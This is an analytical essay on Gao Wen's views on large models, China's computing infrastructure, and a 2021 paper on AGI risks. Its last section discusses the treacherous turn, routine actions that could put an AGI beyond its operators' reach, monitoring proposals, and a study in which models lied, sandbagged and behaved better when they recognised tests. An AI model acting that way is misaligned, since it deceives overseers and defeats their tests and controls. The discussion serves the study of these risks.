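By December 2025 the laboratory was also working on a much smaller model, Kaiyuan-2B. Luo and colleagues built it with two billion parameters, a fifth of the minimum Gao sets for a large model. They wanted to find out how well researchers could do without a big company's budget. They trained it in five phases and repeated the best documents in several of them. In the last three phases they also sorted the documents so that the better ones came later.

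The team used Huawei's Ascend 910A chips, which work only with a number format that can't hold very large values. In early trials, the values inside the network kept growing until training became unstable, so the team changed the network's design to keep them small.

According to Luo and colleagues, Kaiyuan-2B outperforms other fully open models of similar size and comes close to Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.2-3B, whose developers released the models but not the full training recipe. It is strongest in Chinese, mathematics and programming. That range gives it some of the generality that Gao associates with large models, so the ten-billion-parameter line was at best a rough guide to what was possible in 2023.

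Gao is not an author of the PanGu-α or Kaiyuan-2B reports. As director he was responsible for the institution, and his support may have mattered a great deal, but neither report is evidence of his own technical opinions.

### From brain-like computers to large models

In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper proposing a different route, based on brain-like hardware and meta-learning. Liu and colleagues hoped meta-learning would also make AI easier to explain, because researchers would be reproducing human learning mathematically.

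Two years later, in his Study Times piece, Gao still had hopes for brain-like and quantum computing. According to the PKU News summary, their appeal is efficiency. The long article from the same period mentions brain-like chips only in a list of China's achievements, not among his recommendations.

His 2025 People's Daily article mentions neither kind of computing and calls large models "still" the main direction for the foreseeable future. Together, the texts suggest that he changed his mind after ChatGPT.

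That reading goes too far, because the two statements are about different things. The 2021 claim is about hardware for AGI in the full sense. In 2025 Gao was writing about general AI in the broad sense, and about where progress would come from in the foreseeable future. Someone could consistently believe that large models are the best way to make AI more general now and that human-level AI will need a different machine later. Engineers might even one day run large models on brain-like hardware to use less electricity, so the two are not strictly rivals.

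It is also unclear how firmly Gao ever held the older view. The brain-like route was Huang's speciality, and the only evidence that Gao supported it under his own name is one newspaper piece. He did change what he recommended to officials, but he does not say in any text that large models will lead all the way to AGI. His 2025 statement is therefore better understood as a claim about GAI than as a reversal.

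On meta-learning, Gao and his co-authors got the goal right but didn't notice how close one solution was. Large models often don't have to learn a new task from scratch, because a user can teach them many tasks with a few examples in the prompt. This doesn't require a separate program for learning to learn. The PanGu-α team was testing this ability in the year the paper appeared.

Gao's enthusiasm for open release is also new in 2025. He attributes DeepSeek's worldwide success to a design that greatly reduced the cost of training and to the decision to publish the model so that others could adapt it. He argues that open models make AI cheaper to adopt, bring in more developers, help create technical standards, and make the technology more transparent and easier to explain. In 2023 he had listed the lack of an influential open platform among China's weaknesses, and DeepSeek gave him a Chinese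 example of one.

His claim about transparency overlooks a distinction that Luo and colleagues draw between developers who publish only a finished model and those who also publish the training data and methods. When developers publish only the model, outsiders can run and modify it, but they can't check what data it was trained on. Even complete openness would not remove the problem Gao raised in 2023, because a person can inspect every parameter of a model and still not know how its abilities arise.

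### Two colleagues at Peking University

Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argues that China should not concentrate on large language models. In an interview translated in CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, he says China should try several routes to general AI at once, including models of human cognition, new algorithms and learning from "small data".

Zhu says an American story about AI presents big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. He argues that investors who believe it put money into American companies, which widens the real gap, while researchers elsewhere lose the courage to try something else. He wants Chinese scientists to think independently before they decide what to build.

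Gao's account of AI is close to the one Zhu objects to. Gao explains large models by data, computing power and algorithms, and compares China with the United States on each. Their clearest disagreement is over data. If data accounts for most of a model's intelligence, a programme based on small data is at a serious disadvantage. Zhu could answer that this is true of large models but not of intelligence in general, since a child learns to speak from far less language than a chatbot needs. That is a good reason to fund other research, but it doesn't show that other approaches will work, and by 2025 Gao could point to products that millions of people were using.

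Huang Tiejun now holds almost the opposite view to Zhu's. In a 2026 interview, published in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said the path to AGI was found in 2018, the year to which Gao dates the rise of large models. That path is training Transformers to predict the next token, which Huang believes will work for any kind of data. His evidence is Emu3, a successor to the Emu model that Gao had praised. Emu3 uses this one method for text, images and video and, according to Huang, performs about as well as models designed for each. A version that also controls a robot matched specialised systems on a test involving long sequences of actions.

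Huang says that AGI already exists "to a certain extent", by which he means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks. Gao calls roughly the same thing GAI and also considers it achieved, so although Huang's claim sounds much bolder than anything in Gao's texts, much of the difference is in the definition. Huang says that if AGI requires self-awareness, it has not been achieved or the question is open.

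Gao and Huang differ more on whether the present method is enough. Huang treats next-token prediction as the only universal route and wants to scale it up, using scientific measurements as training data once text runs out. He concedes that experiments still have to confirm his belief that it extends to every kind of data. Gao calls large models the main direction, which leaves room for others. In 2023 he asked for research into the principles behind large models and into new designs for them.

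Huang also sees less need than Gao to understand those principles first. He argues that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of flight, and that a field that waited for a full theory of intelligence might not build AI in 300 years. He says he used to think that understanding had to come first but later freed himself from the idea. Gao's texts seem to show a similar change of mind, but he does not describe it openly as Huang does. Gao has not asked anyone to stop building until the theory is ready, but he sees the missing explanation as a source of danger as well as a scientific puzzle.

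## Why does he put computing power first, and what has his laboratory built?

Gao used to put data ahead of computing power. In 2023 he credited data with more than 60% of the influence on a large model's intelligence, and he listed the shortage of computing power fifth among six Chinese weaknesses, just after the shortage of good Chinese data. In his People's Daily article of February 2025, he counts data among China's advantages and names computing power, theory and talent as areas that still face big challenges. He no longer asks publishers and internet companies to open their holdings to AI developers. He also gives the national computing network its own recommendation, whereas in 2023 he combined it with data.

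His laboratory would benefit from this advice because it builds computing clusters and works on the network he wants. He was still its director in July 2026, when he spoke about that network at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

### A utility like electricity or water

Gao's argument follows from his view that large models are the product of data, computing power and algorithms. A developer who has the data and algorithms but too few machines can't train the model. In 2025 he called computing power the key to unlocking the value of data, which may explain the new emphasis, since China's huge stock of data is of little use to AI developers without machines to process it.

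He says computing power has become as important to production as electricity and water. He wants the state to join the country's large computing centres into one system and one market, so that businesses everywhere can afford to use them.

Like electricity, computing power is needed by many industries, few of which can afford to build their own supply, and unused chip time can't be recovered. But a kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it, while programmers usually have to adapt software written for a Huawei chip before it runs well on an Nvidia chip, or the reverse. The customer's data also has to reach the machine.

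Gao's praise for DeepSeek is compatible with his case for computing power, because cheaper models attract more users even though they need fewer machines to train. Much of the demand for computing power now comes from people using finished models. According to official figures in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* (2026), models in China were processing an average of more than 140 trillion tokens a day by the end of March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level of early 2024.

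### The shortage he described in 2023

Chinese planners measure AI computing centres in "P", short for petaflops. One petaflop is a million billion (10¹⁵) operations a second, and 1,000P make an exaflop.

In the 2023 article, Gao writes that demand was exploding while the supply of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI, grew slowly. He says the shortage was worldwide but especially severe in China. More than 30 Chinese cities were building or proposing AI computing centres, but most were aiming for only about 1,000P. The supercomputing centres had plenty of domestic AI chips, but many were years old and too slow to train large models. The cloud companies' centres were busy with commercial work. Gao puts the cost of privately deploying a model with hundreds of billions of parameters at nearly 20 to 30 million yuan a year, which he considers high.

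China has built much more computing power since then. Thirty centres of 1,000P would have had 30 exaflops in total. At the end of June 2026, the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power, 177% more than a year earlier, according to HK01's *China's First All-Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Enters Service* (2026). The two totals may count different kinds of operations, but that could hardly explain a seventyfold difference.

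Even so, large companies still complain of a shortage. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that supply was limiting the use of its models. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because, its president said, the company had long been unable to get the chips it wanted to buy. Gao's 2023 diagnosis therefore still holds for at least one of China's biggest buyers, although his figures are out of date.

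### Pengcheng Cloud Brain II

The laboratory's best-known machine, Cloud Brain II, is about as large as one of those city centres. SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* reported that Huawei and the laboratory launched the first phase at 100 petaflops and planned to reach at least 1,000 the following year. In September 2020 the machine moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan District, where the project covers about 3,000 square metres. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported that it was about to start computing tests and that 1,000 petaflops was still a goal. In 2023 Gao described the machine as exaflop-class (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), so the laboratory had reached the goal by then.

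The machine is a Huawei Atlas 900 cluster, with Kunpeng processors for general work and Ascend processors for AI. Huawei rated its Ascend 910 chip at 256 trillion operations a second, so reaching an exaflop would take about 3,900 chips. That rating is for 16-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for most AI training. The Kaiyuan-2B team had to redesign its network because of the 910A's 16-bit format.

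The precision matters because an exaflop is much easier to reach with short numbers than with long ones. TOP500 (2026) ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The leader in June 2026, a different Shenzhen machine called LingKun, reached about 2.2 exaflops. Because of the difference in precision, its advantage over Cloud Brain II is much more than twofold.

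Chip makers now quote speeds for even shorter numbers. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that a new system with 1,024 processors reaches one exaflop with 8-bit numbers and two with 4-bit numbers. If its speed halves again at 16 bits, it would reach about half an exaflop. Each processor would then be about twice as fast as a 910, not four times as fast, as the 8-bit figure suggests.

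Gao says Cloud Brain II has come first in several international rankings, but he doesn't name them. Not every ranking measures how fast a machine trains models. The IO500, which the laboratory's newer cluster led in June 2026, tests only storage, so a cluster could do well on it and still have too few chips to train models quickly.

Gao says that outside users get about 70% of the machine's time and that it has supported almost a thousand Chinese training jobs and algorithm releases. This fits his idea of computing power as a utility, but sharing the machine among so many users leaves little time for any one model.

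### What one exaflop can train

One exaflop, the rated speed of Cloud Brain II, is little for training the largest models. Chips never run at full speed during training because they wait for data and for each other. If Cloud Brain II achieves 40% of its rated speed, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. Cloud Brain II would need about 19 months to perform that many. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take Cloud Brain II about 40 years.

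Both results assume that the laboratory uses the whole machine for one model. If it reserved 70% of the machine's time for outside users, the GPT-4 run would take more than five years. The 40% is also an assumption, but even at 100% the Grok 4 run would take almost 16 years.

Most of the centres that Chinese cities were planning in 2023 were to be about this size. The calculation supports Gao's complaint about their scale, because none of them could have trained a model like GPT-4 in a reasonable time. They could still have been useful, because most companies and universities train smaller models or adapt existing ones. Such a centre would take less than a day to train a model that needs a thousandth as many operations as GPT-4.

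### The successor

In a 2023 article about large models, Gao wrote that the laboratory was developing the next Cloud Brain and expected to finish it in 2025. He described it mainly as a tool for research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, with low-power chips and systems. The focus on 6G is surprising in that article, but he sees AI and communications as closely connected. In 2025 he wrote that AI can manage networks more efficiently and that faster networks can carry the data AI needs.

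Cloud Brain III was running by June 2026, when it led the storage ranking, but it is less clear whether the laboratory had finished it. LabIndex's *PCL*, an entry in an online directory, dates the start of its expansion towards 16 exaflops to early 2026. The entry also describes it as a machine for training models with more than ten trillion parameters, which is not the purpose Gao gave. If the directory is right, the laboratory missed its 2025 date for the full machine. A directory is weak evidence, though, and the 16-exaflop figure is best treated as provisional.

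At that size and the same 40% utilisation, Cloud Brain III would take about 36 days to train GPT-4 and about two and a half years to train Grok 4. It could train 2023-generation models comfortably but would still be too slow for the largest later ones.

Pengcheng Cloud Brain won a first prize in China's State Science and Technology Progress Award in July 2026 (Southcn, *"Pengcheng Cloud Brain" Wins First Prize*, 2026). By then the laboratory's system no longer stood out for its size. In March, Shenzhen had switched on a separate 14,000P cluster with Chinese chips, servers and software (DIGITIMES Asia, *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*, 2026). On 10 July, engineers in Zhengzhou completed the much larger Sugon 8000, which *Small build, massive computing* (Global Times, 2026) describes as China's first domestically developed supercluster with 100,000 AI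 processors.

### Domestic chips and American restrictions

Gao wants China to gradually raise the share of domestic equipment in its computing centres, partly because a few foreign companies dominate the chip market. In 2023 he reported that Nvidia had nearly 84% of the world market for GPUs. Two other American makers, Xilinx and Altera, had almost 62% of the market for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. He presented Huawei's Ascend chips as an alternative that gave Chinese companies *anquan*, by which he meant a secure supply.

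Besides buying Chinese chips, he recommends that designers try new architectures, including chips that process data where they store it, which saves the time and energy of moving it. He also wants a Chinese deep-learning framework (the software developers use to write and train models) and closer cooperation between the framework's developers and chip makers. In 2025 he speaks more bluntly of "domestic substitution" in chips and algorithms.

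American export controls make his argument much stronger, though neither article mentions them. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the Ascend 910. Since October 2022 it has also restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China as a whole. This rule affects Pengcheng Laboratory whether or not it is on the Entity List.

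The controls help explain why a laboratory would choose Huawei chips even where Nvidia's are faster. They also show that a Chinese design is not enough for independence, because Huawei still needed a foreign factory to make the chip in Cloud Brain II. Gao calls that machine China's first fully "autonomous and controllable" computing platform of its class, which is fair for the design but too strong for the manufacture.

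Domestic chips also have a drawback that Gao doesn't discuss. If a centre buys slower chips to secure its supply, it has less computing power in the meantime, and the shortage gets worse. The supercomputing centres he cites show the danger, since they had many domestic AI chips that were no good for large models. The best reply is that chips and software improve only when people use them, and that a state laboratory can cope with the early problems better than a company can. The domestic clusters of 2026 suggest that this strategy has had some success, at least in scale, though their size doesn't show how well they train models.

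### China Computing Net

Gao wants to address the shortage by connecting the machines China already has as well as building more. In 2023 he called for China Computing Net, which would link the national supercomputing centres, the AI computing centres and the data centres of "East Data, West Computing". That state programme moves computing work from the country's crowded east to eight national hubs, several of them in the west.

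Cheap electricity is the main reason to build computing centres in western China. They pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze Delta, according to a China Mobile manager cited by Global Times. LingKun, the Shenzhen machine ranked first in the TOP500, draws about 42 megawatts, or about 370 million kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous running. At those prices, powering a similar machine for a year would cost about 120 million yuan in Inner Mongolia and 280 to 300 million in the eastern regions.

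Pengcheng Laboratory leads China Computing Net, but the central government is now in charge of the wider project. In 2025 Gao used the government's name for it, the national integrated computing network. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for the network, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* (2026).

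Gao gave a fairly sober account of its progress in July 2026. As Webull (2026) reported in a machine-translated news item, he divided the work into three stages:

- The first is to gather the country's computing resources into one database, which shows in real time how each centre is running. He considered this stage 70% complete, with 70% of the resources included. The National Data Administration, the agency responsible for data policy, uses the database.
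- In the second, selected groups of users, such as particular companies, will share computing work among themselves. He expected this to take about five years.
- In the third, the network will open to the public, once the second stage works well and there is a system for billing and management. He thought this might take ten or twenty years.

Gao has never given a schedule like this for AGI. The schedule is also more cautious than his People's Daily article, in which he called for faster work on the network and did not suggest that it might take until the 2040s.

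A centre listed in the database doesn't necessarily accept work from outside, so an official may see that a centre in Gansu has free machines but be unable to send it a job. HK01 reported in August 2026 that a monitoring and scheduling platform was in trial operation and monitored more than 60% of the country's computing power. This is slightly lower than Gao's figure, perhaps because the two count different things.

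To place a job, a scheduler has to find free machines with a suitable type of chip and enough memory and storage, and compare the cost of moving the data with the saving on computing. Tang calls this a very complex optimisation problem, partly because the same job needs different resources at different stages. In its *Research Report on Intelligent Computing Services* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, names scheduling across different chips and common labels for computing resources among the key techniques. Without common labels, a scheduler could not determine whether 100P in one city could do the same work as 100P in another.

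Fang Lei, who heads the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that customers would do this matching themselves, building their own systems for dividing work among suppliers, because they care most about the cost. He sees the state's network as a base for such trade. He also said that renting a fast link between regions now cost 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, when it might once have cost more than a million. His view is compatible with Gao's "unified market", but it gives the state a smaller role than central scheduling would. If Fang is right, companies may not need to wait twenty years for Gao's third stage.

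### Why a training run is harder to share than a queue of jobs

If ten laboratories each want to train a small model, a scheduler can send each job to a computing centre in a different city. Each centre receives the program and data once and returns the result when it finishes. The cleaned training text for PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from Gao's laboratory, came to 1.1 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second would carry it in about 88 seconds, and the centre could then work for weeks without further contact.

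A single training run across two cities is much harder. At every training step, each centre calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that gives the direction and size of its next adjustment. If the centres work on different batches of text, they have to combine their gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model will begin to differ.

For a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 400 gigabytes, or 3,200 gigabits. The same link takes 32 seconds to carry it at every step.

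Whether 32 seconds is a long time depends on how long the calculation takes. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 4 million tokens in a step, the sum is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One centre the size of Cloud Brain II, at 40% utilisation, would finish the step in 12 seconds. Two such centres would each process half of the text in 6 seconds, but would then need 32 seconds to exchange gradients. The step would take 38 seconds in total, so adding the second centre would make training about three times slower.

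Engineers can reduce the delay in several ways. They can rent a faster link, but in this example the second centre would save time only if the link carried more than 530 gigabits a second. They can compress the gradients by storing each number in fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Or they can let each centre take many steps alone and combine the results only occasionally. This last method reduces traffic the most, but if the copies drift too far apart, the final model may be worse.

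HK01 reported that Pengcheng Laboratory plans to improve the link with a direct optical line of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou province, using a new fibre that has four channels and more than four times the usual capacity. Four times 100 gigabits would still be too slow, since the exchange would take 8 seconds. But a single fibre can carry many such signals at once on different wavelengths of light, so a dedicated line could be much faster.

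By one account, engineers have largely solved the problem. In October 2026, Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, about tests of training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart. According to Ginger River Review, he reported that the tests reached 98% of the efficiency of a single-site cluster.

This is possible, but depends heavily on the conditions. In the example above, 98% efficiency would need either a link of about 26,000 gigabits a second or an exchange only once in about 260 steps over the ordinary link. For a model of 2 billion parameters, the gradient would be a hundredth of the size and take a third of a second to send. Distance matters less, because light crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in about a hundredth of a second. Liu's result is good evidence that training between distant sites can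 work. To judge whether it would work for the largest models, one would need to know the model's size, the link's capacity, how often the sites exchanged results, and whether the finished model was as good.

### Idle centres

Critics of China's building programme argue that many small centres waste money. A city may build one to keep up with its neighbours, equip it with domestic chips that local companies don't know how to program, and then find too few customers. This can happen even during a national shortage of computing power, because a company like Tencent needs large numbers of fast chips that work together. A 1,000P centre with unfamiliar chips in a distant city may be of little use to it.

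On a visit to a computing hub in Inner Mongolia in October 2026, Xi praised the industry's growth but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, the Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology lists difficulty matching supply with demand, incompatible chips and slow networks among the industry's growing problems. Tang advises making better use of existing machines. This evidence suggests that there is waste, but doesn't show how much.

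Gao does not answer the criticism directly in his 2023 or 2025 article, and in both he asks for more AI computing centres. He did recognise part of the problem in 2023, when he complained that the centres were too small. His network is also a kind of reply, because a city with few customers of its own can serve customers elsewhere if centres share their spare capacity. Officials should at least be able to use the database he described in July 2026 to see which centres stand idle before they pay for new ones.

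His own schedule weakens this reply. Chips age quickly, as he pointed out when he dismissed the older ones in the supercomputing centres. A centre that opened in 2023 will be obsolete long before the network opens to the public in ten or twenty years. The network can therefore help it only if the restricted second stage proceeds quickly.

Sharing also can't easily turn thirty small centres into one large one, because of the data traffic between them. It works better for separate jobs, such as small training runs and answering users' requests with finished models. Token use is growing, so there will probably be plenty of this work, and centres too small to train a leading model may still be useful for running one.

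## What dangers does the 2021 paper see in general AI?

Gao wants China to have far more computing power, and he also co-authored a paper warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which that computing power might one day run. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* went online on 1 June 2021, eight weeks after the journal received it. In seven pages, it describes how AGI could harm people, how to assess the danger and what to do about it, and it ends with the prospect of catastrophe. Much of this comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. It is the only one of the paper's 23 references that the authors cite more than once.

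### Unexplained models, faulty machines and consciousness

Liu and colleagues begin with models whose reasoning nobody can explain. They imagine a medical system running on a brain-like neurocomputer. Doctors could estimate statistically how often its diagnoses were right, but they couldn't find out which facts about a patient had led to a particular one, so they wouldn't know whether something irrelevant, such as noise in the signal, had affected it. Liu and colleagues also mention that image-generating networks tend to leave out whatever is too hard to draw. Someone who sees only the finished pictures may not notice what is missing.

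Algorithms and hardware can also fail in more ordinary ways. Besides the lost rocket, the authors cite the Wall Street "flash crash", in which they say a mistaken assumption led to badly wrong share prices and a loss of more than a trillion dollars. (Prices recovered most of that loss within the hour.) They also expect hackers to attack AGI once people use it widely. None of these examples involves general intelligence, so the examples show only that AGI would probably share other software's weaknesses. The damage could be greater, though, if people relied on one system for everything.

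Liu and colleagues call the remaining danger uncontrollable consciousness, although much of that passage is about self-improvement. They write that people could control the first version of an AGI well enough, but it might then design better rules for its own development, use them to become more capable, and repeat the process until it was far beyond human understanding. Once conscious, it could also exchange information with others and gradually take over human activities. Lawyers would have to decide whether it was a person or somebody's property.

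Only the legal question clearly depends on consciousness. A program that rewrites its own code faster than people can follow is just as hard to control if it isn't conscious, and programs already exchange information without being conscious.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading Chinese researchers, compares these sources of danger with three categories that Western researchers had already defined: assurance (being able to check what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it working under unusual conditions) and specification (giving it the right goals). The match is loosest between consciousness and specification, since a machine can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious.

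### Ability, motives and behaviour

The authors next propose to assess AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They call this an assessment system, but it is a list of questions with no scale or measurements.

To describe AI's growing ability, Liu and colleagues use an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which they found in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Human abilities form a landscape, where higher ground stands for tasks that are harder for computers. A rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of intelligence. People control how algorithms develop until then, but afterwards computers do the research, and nobody can be sure that their algorithms will always be reliable.

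On this view, the danger could begin before AGI exists, because a computer might learn to design AI while it still couldn't do many other things that people do.

In the section on motives, the authors first consider human motives and ask how people can keep control of AI weapons, avoid an arms race and prevent AI from making society more unequal. They then consider the machine's own motives. They say a weak AI that people can control is no cause for worry, but once AI is conscious and surpasses people in every respect, it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep obeying people. They call this the "treacherous turn", citing Bostrom.

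In Bostrom's account, an AI whose aims people would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It stops pretending once it is too strong for them to stop. Its aims don't have to change, and it needs to understand its situation but doesn't need to be conscious. Liu and colleagues keep the change in behaviour but leave out the reason for it, which makes their version vaguer. They also tie the danger to consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for.

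Liu and colleagues come closer to Bostrom when they discuss how an AGI might behave, which they treat as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may have different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. For example, shareholders can't check everything a manager does. With AGI, people would be the principals and the machine the agent, and it could use its greater knowledge to work out strategies of its own. Liu and colleagues conclude that people could not infer from good behaviour in early tests that an AGI will be reliable later. Bostrom also treats the control of superintelligence as a principal-agent problem, but the paper does not cite him here.

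### What a test can show

A short calculation shows when they are right about testing. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new system has dangerous aims. A safe system passes every test. If a dangerous one gives itself away in 1% of tests, the probability that it passes 100 independent tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 100 passes, the chance that the system is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04.

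The tests have reduced the risk from 10% to about 4%. But if a dangerous system recognises every test and always behaves safely during it, it passes as reliably as a safe one. In that case the risk stays at 10%, however many tests the engineers run.

The value of testing therefore depends on how well a system can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly, for example by lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across more than 180 test environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

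However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised the tests. They acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement would disappear in real use.

This is good evidence for the warning in the 2021 paper. It also suggests that the problem can arise in models well short of AGI, whether or not they are conscious. But the tests did detect covert actions, so it would be too strong to say early testing reveals nothing about later behaviour.

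### Rules, monitors and standards

Liu and colleagues propose some remedies for the research stage and others for when AGI is in use. At the research stage, they first want models that people can understand, and they hope to get there through brain-like design, meta-learning and a mathematical theory of why deep learning works. They also want researchers to find out what each part of a network contributes to the whole.

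*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions whether meta-learning would help. A single general learning method might be easier to study than many special-purpose ones, but it might also be more abstract and so harder to understand. Researchers avoid this difficulty when they search for a mathematical theory, because they can do so whatever kind of system they study.

The authors also want explicit rules on what an AGI may do. They imagine an AGI as two linked networks, a value network that would guide decisions and an action network that would carry them out. They concede that people could hardly constrain the value network directly, because its algorithm is complex and its data are beyond human control. Programmers would therefore add rules to the action network and check every action against them.

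Individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. Renting a server, copying a file and changing a password are all routine, but together they could put an AGI out of its operators' reach. The monitoring proposed in the paper partly addresses this because it would track actions over time. If the actions departed from acceptable values, someone or something outside the AGI would interrupt it.

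The monitor would use trusted computing, which Liu and colleagues compare to an immune system. Trusted computing normally checks that a computer is running only software its owner has approved, by comparing the software with the approved version. There is no approved version of good behaviour in every situation, so people would first have to say what they want from an AGI, which is the same problem that made the value network hard to control.

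Their last proposal for the research stage is a set of technical standards for model design, training methods, data sets and security guarantees. Most of their discussion of design and training concerns speed and convenience. For example, if developers use the same building blocks, chip makers can design hardware that runs them faster. That would help people build AGI at least as much as it would help them control it. The standards for security guarantees address the danger directly, but the authors say only that these should be general, clear and practicable.

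They expect some of the dangers during use to come from people. They want better detection of deepfakes, supported by new laws and training for journalists. They ask designers to put safety first in cars, medicine and factories, and mention aircraft accidents in which the autopilot was wrong and the crew could not take over. They also warn against malicious components from outside suppliers. These precautions are sensible for any software, and governments could adopt them without believing in AGI.

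### Choosing what an AGI wants

The authors' proposals for AGI itself depend more heavily on Bostrom. They say that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, might betray people, so people should choose its motives beforehand. They list four ways of doing this. *Superintelligence 14*, a guide for an online reading group, finds the same four in Bostrom's ninth chapter:

- **Direct specification.** People write the AGI's values into it, either as rules or as a goal to achieve.
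- **Domesticity.** They give it limited ambitions, so that it has no wish to interfere with most of the world.
- **Augmentation.** They start with a being whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent.
- **Indirect normativity.** They give it a procedure for working out what it should value.

Liu and colleagues are sceptical of direct specification. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human, but it leaves "harm" and "human" undefined and gives no reason for excluding animals and digital minds. A goal can also go wrong, since a machine told to keep people smiling could do so by stimulating their facial muscles. With augmentation, good motives might not survive a great increase in intelligence. Liu and colleagues raise no objection to domesticity or indirect normativity, but don't recommend either.

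*Superintelligence 14* gives a less pessimistic view of rules. The well-known failures show only that a few people couldn't write good ones in a short time, and a thousand researchers might do better in ten years. According to the guide, Bostrom is asking which combination of methods suits a given situation. The guide suggests, for instance, that domesticity could make rules easier to write, because they would have to cover less of the world. The 2021 paper leaves out the idea of combining methods, which would have been useful to research planners.

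Choosing good motives is of little use unless people can get them into the machine. Bostrom calls the difficulty of doing this the value-loading problem. An AGI may meet an unlimited number of situations, so nobody can write a table with the right response to each. Liu and colleagues suggest using an evolutionary algorithm or reinforcement learning instead. An evolutionary algorithm generates rules at random, scores them, keeps the best and repeats the process. With reinforcement learning, the system would build up values as it pursued rewards.

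The results of both methods depend on the scoring. If people score what they can see, a system that only acts as if it shared their values will score as well as one that shares them.

The authors then discuss how humans acquire values, a process they think only a simulated brain could copy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers the whole passage incoherent, because the authors first call evolutionary algorithms feasible and then seem to say that only brain emulation would work. The original is a little more cautious than the English translation, since it says evolutionary algorithms *may* be one feasible way.

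The jump probably arises because the authors summarised Bostrom so briefly that they merged his separate proposals. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, lists the methods of value loading in chapter 12 of Bostrom's book. Associative value accretion, in which an AI would pick up values from experience, as people seem to, comes just after evolution and reinforcement learning. The difficult passage fits this method, which the authors never introduce.

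They also take it for granted that value loading, or giving an AI human values, is hard. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers this a serious flaw in Bostrom's argument. He says that an AI capable of manipulating people would have to understand their morality, and asks why it should then be difficult to make it follow that morality. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people who have died, so that the AI can't change their minds, and telling it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of.

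Language models support the first half of his argument, because they can discuss right and wrong fluently although nobody wrote a definition of either into them. The second half is weaker, because a con artist also understands morality. Davis has shown that an AI could know what people want, but it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge.

### Why the default result would be catastrophic

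The paper ends with the claim that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, according to the Oxford Martin School's account of Bostrom's book. Intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, which would do the same, and machines would soon be far more intelligent than people.

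The authors do not set out their argument in order. A complete version needs something like these six premises:

1. Computers will one day be able to design AI without human help.
2. Each improvement will then make the next one quicker, until AI far surpasses people.
3. An AI that far surpasses people could take control of the resources they depend on.
4. Intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it, so unless people manage to choose an AI's aims, it will probably have aims that conflict with theirs.
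5. Whatever its aims, such an AI would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being stopped.
6. People can't discover its aims by testing it while it is weak.

It follows that if an intelligence explosion happens before people have learned to choose an AI's aims, the result will be a catastrophe.

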